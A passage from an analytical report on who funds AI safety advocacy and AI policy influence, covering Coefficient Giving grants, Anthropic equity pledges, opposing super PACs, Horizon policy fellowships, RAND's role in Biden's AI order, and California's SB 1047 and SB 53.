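The pledges come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their equity, so the pledges' value depends on the company's. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values them at $112 billion, based on the price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November. That is almost three times the estimate from seven months earlier, although the founders had not promised anything more. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that the pledge names no recipients. The founders could give large sums to AI policy groups, or they could spend the money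 on other causes, such as bednets.

A different problem with the $5.9 billion is that its largest part, $3.9 billion in Coefficient grants, includes a great deal of funding for causes other than AI. Good Ventures highlights its support for David Baker, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins and whose team has developed an improved flu vaccine. Other grants have gone to malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and cleaner air. Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million, or 13% of the $3.9 billion. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates its AI safety research grants since 2017 at $336 million. Even if none of that overlaps with the $519 million, the two together make up less than a quarter of the $3.9 billion. The $336 million estimate should be treated with caution, however, because the same article later describes it as everything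 Coefficient has given to all causes since 2011. The later description is wrong by more than a factor of ten, since Coefficient Giving counts over $4 billion in grants since 2014.

Bull Moose Project's press release nevertheless describes the whole sum, rounded up to $6 billion, as spending in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. This is false of the grants for malaria and medical research. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant of any kind, $212 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The press release's method would count that grant as support for Democrats and left-wing causes too.

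The report also counts more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of them to Democrats. Moskovitz gave $135 million of this, and the other donors it names include LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried. Republicans have reason to care that these donors lean so heavily towards one party, but donating to Democrats does not necessarily mean supporting AI regulation. Moskovitz and Tuna committed $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump, when AI rules played no part in the election. The 99.8% figure also covers only publicly recorded donations. Bankman-Fried said after FTX collapsed that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but had kept the Republican gifts "dark" because he expected hostile press coverage. His fraud conviction makes his word unreliable, but disclosure records alone could not disprove the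 claim.

Without the pledges, the unrelated causes and the party donations, Coefficient's share of the Bull Moose total is somewhat under $1 billion over about a decade. That amount covers all AI safety work, and neither the critics' totals nor Coefficient's own show what part of it went to policy advocacy. Pirate Wires says that six EA-aligned grantmakers deployed $1.25 billion in 2025, but that figure doesn't show it either. Coefficient's AI safety commitments that year were $351 million, and much of the rest probably went to other causes.

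The critics are right that the money is growing fast and comes from few people. Coefficient's AI safety commitments will have risen about sixfold in two years if it meets its forecast for 2026. Weiss-Blatt told Fortune that the ecosystem was "top down", not grassroots. Campos and Schiff largely support her in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They trace the field to a small group of private donors, stress its close relationship with major philanthropists, and contrast this "elite-led project" with mass movements such as the one on climate change. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, so he is describing the field from inside. However, a few donors can fund many groups without directing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than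 Weiss-Blatt and David Sacks claim.

### The other side's money

Opponents of strict AI rules have spent less on research into AI risk and more on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates of both parties, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Public First set out to raise at least $50 million in response. Sacks also launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI.

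Leading the Future's $125 million is better compared with other election money than with Coefficient's billions. A super PAC can use nearly all of its money to help or defeat candidates. Good Ventures cannot legally spend any of its money that way, and grants for alignment research would do little to help a candidate. On the sums above, the opponents of strict rules started well ahead in election money.

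Spending on AI lobbying is harder to compare because companies' federal filings give one total for each quarter and a list of issues, without dividing the money among them. In 2024, before the biggest fights over AI legislation, Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and taxes, so counting its whole budget as AI lobbying would overstate the amount, just as counting grants for bednets would overstate spending on AI advocacy.

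Anthropic's donations make it hard to divide the two sides simply into industry and its critics. Pixel Envy describes the campaign as a contest over whether OpenAI or Anthropic writes AI policy. That description fits the election spending reasonably well, since executives or investors from AI companies give large sums to both sides. It fits the grants less well, because Coefficient was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, and Coefficient's main donor now wants Anthropic to slow down.

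Opponents of regulation are no better at telling audiences who pays them. Leading the Future's advocacy group, Build American AI, has spent money on a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. Wired reported, according to a summary by Pixel Envy, that a marketing agency working for the group offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. An agency employee said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. This is close to astroturfing, because viewers may take the paid message for the influencer's own opinion.

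The Bull Moose report reached many readers through a New York Post article that quoted Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, on the "huge ecosystem" promoting doom. Pixel Envy notes that the article did not mention who funds Leamer's group. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. A former Trump chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump has given it $1 million. None of this makes the report's arithmetic wrong.

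### Who gains if Anthropic's shares rise

Some critics think the funders of AI safety have a financial reason to want regulation. They call this regulatory capture, which happens when a company or industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A large company can often afford lawyers, audits and safety reports that would strain a small rival, so a costly rule may protect it from competition. If a foundation owns shares in that company and also pays groups to campaign for the rule, the campaign could make the foundation richer.

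The commentator Kevin Bass made the most elaborate version of the argument in September 2026. Bass (2026) claims that Anthropic shares worth $500 million in early 2025 had grown to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, and that they make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. He says Good Ventures funds both METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He argues that the journalism spreads alarm, which creates demand for testing, and that Anthropic's growth pays for more journalism and testing.

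Moskovitz does not deny having had a large stake in Anthropic. A New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) says he was among the company's earliest investors and was once a nonvoting observer on its board. He and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so his account does not confirm that Good Ventures holds the shares. Declining to name it is a poor way to answer a question about a conflict of interest. If a private foundation holds the shares, it will have to list them in its annual returns.

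Giving the shares to a nonprofit removes the motive of personal enrichment, but the nonprofit still has more to spend if the share price rises. If Bass's figure is roughly right, the stake would cover more than seven years of Coefficient's AI safety spending at its 2026 rate. A grantmaker who believes its work may prevent human extinction could care far more about that money than about personal wealth.

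Bass is wrong about the organisations that supposedly serve this interest. He says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since deliberately sought money elsewhere, including from the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR is vulnerable in a different way, because it needs AI companies to let it test their unreleased models. No law requires them to, and they might refuse next time if METR writes a harsh report. That would give METR a reason to be gentle with OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

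The argument also depends on which rules the funders want. A duty to publish safety plans might cost a start-up a lot and Anthropic little, though it would hardly affect Google. A halt to frontier AI development would badly hurt Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He risks little by saying this, so his grants are a better test than his statements. The theory of capture looks weak if the groups he funds push for limits that Anthropic opposes, and much stronger if they always stop at rules that Anthropic already follows.

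Bass thinks the funders' financial ties make them vocal about regulation, while Williams thinks the same ties should make them timid about it. Both could be right about different policies, since a shareholder might welcome paperwork requirements but dread a halt to development. But the shareholding alone is not enough to determine which of them is right about any particular grant.

Coefficient declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the accusation that its side was promoting rules to favour Anthropic. Anthropic has said that effective governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended its role as a funder more directly in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said that creating guardrails for AI suited philanthropy because government moves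 more slowly, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. That is a good reason for someone other than the companies to pay for the work, though the argument would be stronger if the funder had no stake in them.

Coefficient took a more concrete step in October 2026. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient will now normally give the malaria charity any equity it receives from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. The policy is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent", so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies it funds. This is a real safeguard, and by adopting it Coefficient concedes that its critics had identified a real problem. But the policy applies "going forward", and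 Moskovitz and Tuna acquired their Anthropic stake years earlier. It would be more convincing if the couple named the nonprofit that holds those shares and said when it will sell them.

The policy also does not cover the money Coefficient hopes to attract from other donors. Semafor calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to become one of the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Berger has projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though Stan noted in September that this depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Coefficient therefore has reason to stay on good terms with people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's value, even if it never owns another share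 in the company.

People inside the movement worry about this too, partly for a different reason. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that two major donors, Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, are heavily exposed to AI valuations. He asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted thought it might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled. Policy groups would still need money to pay their staff.

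### What a grant can prove

Financial records are good evidence of dependence on donors. Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Some of the drop may be an accounting effect, since a charity can record a large grant in one year and spend it over several. But an organisation whose income varies this much has every reason to care what its few big donors think. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project whose request for $1 million was rejected by Coefficient Giving, as saying there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." In October 2025, Coefficient itself called for more donors. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argued that a broader funding base would make the field more resilient and allow it to explore more directions.

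A funder can influence a group that depends on its money without giving any orders. A researcher who suspects that the funder dislikes a proposal may never write the proposal down, and that decision leaves no record. Such self-censorship is the most plausible way for money to distort AI policy work, and grant databases are almost useless for detecting it.

Funding ties are poor evidence of motive, as the case of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety, shows. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, also led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may come first because SaferAI favours it or because its rivals are worse, and only the published method and the evidence behind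 each score can help readers tell which. SaferAI should still publish a conflict-of-interest policy, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says it has not done.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety turned against effective altruism even though the center received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI also received a grant from Open Philanthropy, in 2017, but Greg Brockman did not become an ally and now helps to fund Leading the Future.

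## Staff placed in governments and think tanks

Donors can also fund policy fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in legislators' offices, government agencies or think tanks, usually for a year or two, while an outside organisation pays their salaries. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, runs the best-known fellowship with ties to effective altruism. Critics say the fellowship gives a few donors influence over how AI policy is written, while Horizon says it supplies expertise that the government lacks.

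### How a fellowship works

Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews and a short paid work test, according to its latest call for applications, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Those selected train part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then choose which offices to approach as hosts, with introductions and interview coaching from Horizon, and each office decides whom to accept.

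Horizon pays junior fellows a base salary of $78,000, fellows $130,000 and a new class of senior fellows at least $190,000. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. According to the call, the host organisation fully supervises and directs the work.

The programme has grown quickly. *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from Horizon Institute for Public Service in January, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 due to start this year. By Horizon's own count, over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Horizon has also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster route into federal agencies for people who already have substantial work experience.

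The rules on what a fellow may work on depend on the host. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* allows outside groups to pay fellows if the programme mainly serves the fellow's education, but bars those fellows from working on issues related to the funder's interests. The supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much at the start of the fellowship, every quarter, and at the end. The House ethics manual, quoted in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, likewise forbids duties that would benefit the sponsor, but the House requires no report. Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained in a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce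 Committee (2024), that agencies need not report these arrangements to the government's central personnel office.

The Senate's ban is hard to apply to a foundation. If an oil company pays a fellow's salary, the fellow clearly shouldn't work on drilling rules. But Coefficient Giving's main interest in AI is a belief that the technology is dangerous. If a belief counts as an interest, Horizon's fellows can't work on AI at all, and a fellow from a cancer charity can't work on cancer research. If it doesn't, the ban doesn't cover the influence that worries Horizon's critics. The ban is even harder to apply because Dustin Moskovitz also had a financial interest, the Anthropic shares he held until he moved them to a nonprofit in 2025.

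Enforcement has also been poor. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that places fellows of its own, checked 442 Senate reports from 2016 to 2018. About 14% did not say who was paying the fellow, according to POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Even a complete form names only the immediate sponsor, not the sponsor's donors, so a senator could report a Horizon fellow correctly without mentioning Coefficient Giving.

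### The fellows Politico found

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico published "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". Lazzaro (2023) summarised his findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three of them worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI companies. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The critics in Bordelon's article feared that the network would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies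 now.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy published a list of its first 15 fellows, including the one in Heinrich's office, with their backgrounds and host organisations. Lazzaro's later claim that the funder was exerting influence "covertly" is therefore wrong about the fellows' names. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. A third worked on biosecurity rather than AI. At least three had worked at research centres concerned with existential or long-term risk, but Heinrich's fellow was an astrophysicist from the chipmaker Nvidia, and another fellow joined a civil liberties group's project on equity in government technology.

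Open Philanthropy was less consistent in describing how it chose fellows. When it announced the fellowship on the effective altruism forum in 2021, its first criterion after seniority was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". In a question-and-answer thread, Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, the organisers said this preference distinguished the fellowship from older ones. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the public application page for the second cohort, does not use the word "longtermist". It asks for interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, which could describe almost any technology scholar.

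An attentive reader of the public application page could have worked out the rest, because the page linked to Open Philanthropy's priorities and to careers advice from 80,000 Hours. The forum was also open to everyone. But a Senate chief of staff would have learned much more from the forum post than from the application page, and had no particular reason to look for the post.

Horizon took over the programme from Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run the fellowship independently from the beginning, with a "really hands-off relationship" to the foundation. Horizon takes no policy positions and turns away donors who want to fund fellows in order to influence specific policy outcomes. It has also told reporters that it does not screen applicants for ideology.

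That may well be true of Horizon today, but it describes the programme's first year poorly. The organisers then wanted fellows who shared the funder's priorities, and a donor who helps to choose people on that basis doesn't need to tell them what to write.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

Two months later Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a respected think tank that has long done research for the Pentagon, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results.

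RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, worked together in the Biden White House before moving to RAND. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reports that Politico called both men "well-known effective altruists". Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. The largest gift, described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, arrived in the month of the order, and Matheny could spend it at his discretion.

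Cruz pursued the matter in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. He also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee a month before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson said the think tank had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions.

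Cruz's comparison with the testimony is the better evidence because anyone can check it, but it doesn't prove who wrote the reporting rule. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. Alstott may have given officials the idea for the rule, or may have told the Senate what his former colleagues were already planning. Early drafts with the writers' names on them would show who wrote it.

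Other parts of Cruz's letter are unreliable. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it never was. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, though Matheny had left it in December 2023. This only partly defends Matheny, because he was still a trustee while RAND was advising on an order that would bind Anthropic. He should not have held both roles at once.

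RAND's part in the order is the clearest case of undisclosed involvement in the Politico series. Someone who read the order when it came out could not have known that a think tank with a large grant from Open Philanthropy had helped write it. But think tanks often send draft language to officials, and the Senate's ethics guidance expressly allows outside groups to do so. Matheny also told his staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

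On 14 December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up a federal AI Safety Institute, to ask how the institute would choose and oversee the research it funded (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, 2023). Politico identified RAND as the expected recipient of a grant. Their question about open competition was fair, and it would have applied to any think tank in RAND's position.

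Most of these policies did not last. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Shortly before the change, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) had asked for the institute to play a larger role in countering Chinese AI. Matheny still runs RAND, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

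### Britain in 2023

The British government changed its position on AI even faster. In a March 2023 white paper, it promised light regulation and gave little space to existential risk. That November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Laurie Clarke had reported in Politico in September that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping his plans.

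In 2023, Rishi Sunak gave £100 million to a new AI taskforce and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times that April against a race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and the predecessor of METR, both of which Open Philanthropy had funded.

People who feared AI could cause human extinction had more direct power in London than any fellow had in Washington, because they ran the government's main AI body. They hadn't hidden their views to get those jobs. Sunak appointed Hogarth two months after the newspaper article, possibly because of it. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, so the companies had at least as good a chance to persuade him.

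The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the Labour government kept after the 2024 election. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### From a donor to the chip controls

The restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the Biden administration introduced in October 2022, offer the best chance to trace one placed person's work from donor to policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to reconstruct how Benjamin Buchanan, one of the officials involved, got his job.

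Buchanan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of the center's funding, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. When Matheny joined the White House in 2021, he brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and asked him to help with AI policy. Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

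The connection runs from Moskovitz's money to a think tank, then to the White House and a major policy, but the records don't show that it shaped the policy's content. They cover Buchanan's hiring and salary, and not what he proposed, who disagreed or what would have happened without him. Many national security officials with no interest in effective altruism also wanted to keep the best chips away from the Chinese military. Buchanan told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

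Georgetown continued to pay his salary while he worked in the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy had supported his earlier career, but Cruz's claim that Moskovitz was paying officials' salaries does not hold for this appointment, though it may for others.

The Examiner also suggests a commercial motive, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 urging it to keep the export controls. The timing makes this unconvincing, since the first restrictions came more than two years before that letter, when Anthropic had not yet released a product. The rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025 was a later, broader one that set limits for most of the world.

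The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two fellows' profiles on Horizon's website that mention export controls. One fellow had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, had a Horizon fellow in his office before August 2025, when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill.

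### How much can a fellow change?

Critics argue that staff placed in an office influence what it discusses. They can do this without disobeying anyone. Suppose a senator asks her fellow for a one-page memo on which AI problems deserve a hearing. The fellow has spent years reading about engineered pathogens and rogue AI, so he puts them first and mentions biased hiring software near the end. The senator agrees with the memo and schedules the hearing. Although she directed his work throughout, as Horizon promises, she adopted his priorities.

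Horizon's reply that hosts direct the work is therefore true but incomplete. It rules out a fellow secretly taking instructions from a donor, but not the influence that any knowledgeable adviser has over a busy employer, which is why offices want fellows.

The host offices' later actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Blumenthal's licensing plan fits the critics' account, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly proposed licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023. In May 2024, Heinrich, Rounds and Young joined Schumer in publishing a roadmap for AI policy that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation. The roadmap proposed no licensing system, so if the three fellows were meant to deliver strict regulation, they failed.

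Fellows also differ among themselves. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has recruited others. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows doubt effective altruism itself and the case for export controls. The source was friendly to Horizon, but the Examiner notes that some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

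Horizon's strongest defence is that the government needs its fellows' expertise. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that fewer than 1% of people who earn doctorates in AI go into government. It quotes Cruz himself saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Despite its criticism, POGO accepts that fellows can bring valuable expertise to House offices, which it reports lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015. An office without a fellow may rely more on company lobbyists.

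Offices accept fellows because they are short of technical staff, but that shortage does not explain why one foundation should pay for so many of them. Congress could hire more technical staff with public money. Zwetsloot made a similar point in 2023, telling the Chronicle that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves".

Companies also pay for fellows. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had earlier paid for associates to work in the White House science office, according to a Politico report that Cruz cites. The practice is older than these cases and extends beyond technology. POGO found that the American Nuclear Society had paid $60,000 to a fellow who worked on an energy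 bill in 2016, while the society endorsed the bill and lobbied for nuclear provisions that became part of it.

These cases are more worrying than Horizon's in one respect, because a company with products to sell has a more obvious motive than a foundation. Horizon now says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. But the comparison doesn't clear Horizon. In a forum thread, *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a member of the movement called worries about the funder's investments and family ties "a very reasonable thing to say", but guessed that Horizon would not look unusually risky beside the rest of Washington's influence industry.

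### Who knew about the ties

Horizon's fellowship does not fit the charge of undisclosed affiliation well. Its main funder published the grants and the names of the first fellows, and Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows. The movement's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so the connection is still public.

The charge is more persuasive when applied to what a host office would ordinarily learn. The Senate form lists Horizon but not its funders. Some of Horizon's money comes through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy clients, and the Examiner could not identify those clients. In 2021 the organisers told the movement that they wanted people aligned with longtermist priorities, while public descriptions of the programme emphasised expertise and public service. A senator could reasonably want to know that before giving a fellow the AI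 portfolio.

POGO's rules for its fellows suggest an inexpensive remedy. It posts a disclosure report for each fellow, requires the fellow to agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and limits its contact with fellows during the placement to employment matters. Horizon could not copy the second rule without abandoning AI policy, but it could adopt the other two and add the names of its largest donors to each report. If the Senate required the same of every sponsor, offices that take fellows paid for by Microsoft or Nvidia would also have to disclose that funding.

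## Public descriptions of bills compared with their legal text

Legislators vote on the text of a bill, but most people learn about it from a press release or a news report. Comparing a bill's text with its publicity can show whether its backers understated what it would do. The parts to check are the size of model or company the bill covers, the powers it gives the government, and the penalties.

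It is harder to find out who wrote a bill. California calls a group that brings a proposal to a legislator, and often helps draft it, a "sponsor", and official analyses of the bill name the group. Congress has no such role for outside groups, so an organisation can write half of a federal bill without appearing in any record of it.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. He promised "common-sense safety standards" for the largest AI systems, and later said he was only asking companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already promised to do.

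The bill did more than that. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million, which probably excluded every model then on sale. Developers could not release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. They also had to be able to shut the model down completely. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could bring a fine of 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation.

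Wiener's description was true but understated the bill. The companies had promised to run tests, but they had not agreed to let a court punish them for releasing a model that failed. He was hardly hiding this, since newspapers carried arguments about the "kill switch" for months and anyone could find the ban on unsafe releases in the bill.

Some of the bill's opponents described it less accurately than Wiener did. Investors warned that start-up founders could go to prison. An early version required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, but only people who knowingly lied would have risked prison. Wiener removed the provision in August.

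SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was linked to effective altruism through Open Philanthropy's funding of its sister charity. Encode Justice, which a high-school student founded in 2020, did not describe itself as part of the movement. Economic Security California Action came from campaigns for guaranteed income and against corporate concentration. Wiener named all three in his announcements, so the public knew who was behind the bill, though not necessarily who funded the sponsors.

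Dan Hendrycks's conflict of interest was more troubling. He directs the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from a law requiring safety tests. He gave up his stake in July 2024 after press reports about it, but he should have done so before the Action Fund sponsored the bill.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener weakened SB 1047 before its final vote by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic had asked for both changes and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

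Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the group and had criticised SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" policy that relied heavily on disclosure. Wiener rewrote his smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
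|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| **Dangerous models** | Developer may not release them | Developer publishes how it assesses and manages the danger |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
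| **Reporting an incident** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Largest penalty** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's official name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, describes it well. The law cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. A company can publish a plan, follow it fully and still release something dangerous without violating SB 53. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to face the main duties.

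The text of SB 53 also makes the reason for the law clear, and a legislator who read it would not have thought it was about consumer rights. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, an AI-run cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. News coverage repeated this. *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* described the bill as targeting "extreme risks" and named the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress among its opponents.

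SB 53 is a modest law, but a leaked draft of a White House executive order, reproduced in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, called it "complex and burdensome" and blamed such laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". No clause of SB 53 supports that claim about motives. Its revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, whereas a law designed to protect large companies from competition would do the opposite.

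Wiener and his allies publicly accepted the losses. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 as well, and the third sponsor was now the Secure AI Project, led by Nick Beckstead. Gleiberman used Beckstead's early work promoting poverty charities as evidence of the movement's double message. Through its leadership, the new group had ties to effective altruism at least as strong as the Action Fund's, yet it backed a much weaker bill. In September 2025, Wiener cut another provision, which would have required outside audits from 2030.

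SB 53's backers gave some warning that they might seek more regulation later. The law's opening findings state that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. In its endorsement, Anthropic listed improvements it hoped to see later, including more detail about how companies test their models. These statements gave legislators notice that the law might be broadened or made more detailed, but not that a licensing system or a pause might follow.

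California has since gone somewhat further, with Newsom signing AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors by 2029. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, neither of the AI bills he had just signed revived SB 1047's kill switch, though Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in Congress, wants one in federal law. This doesn't prove that SB 53's sponsors were planning a sequence of laws in 2025. They had openly asked for audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024 and lost, so anyone who followed that fight already knew they wanted more than SB 53 gave them.

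### New York's RAISE Act

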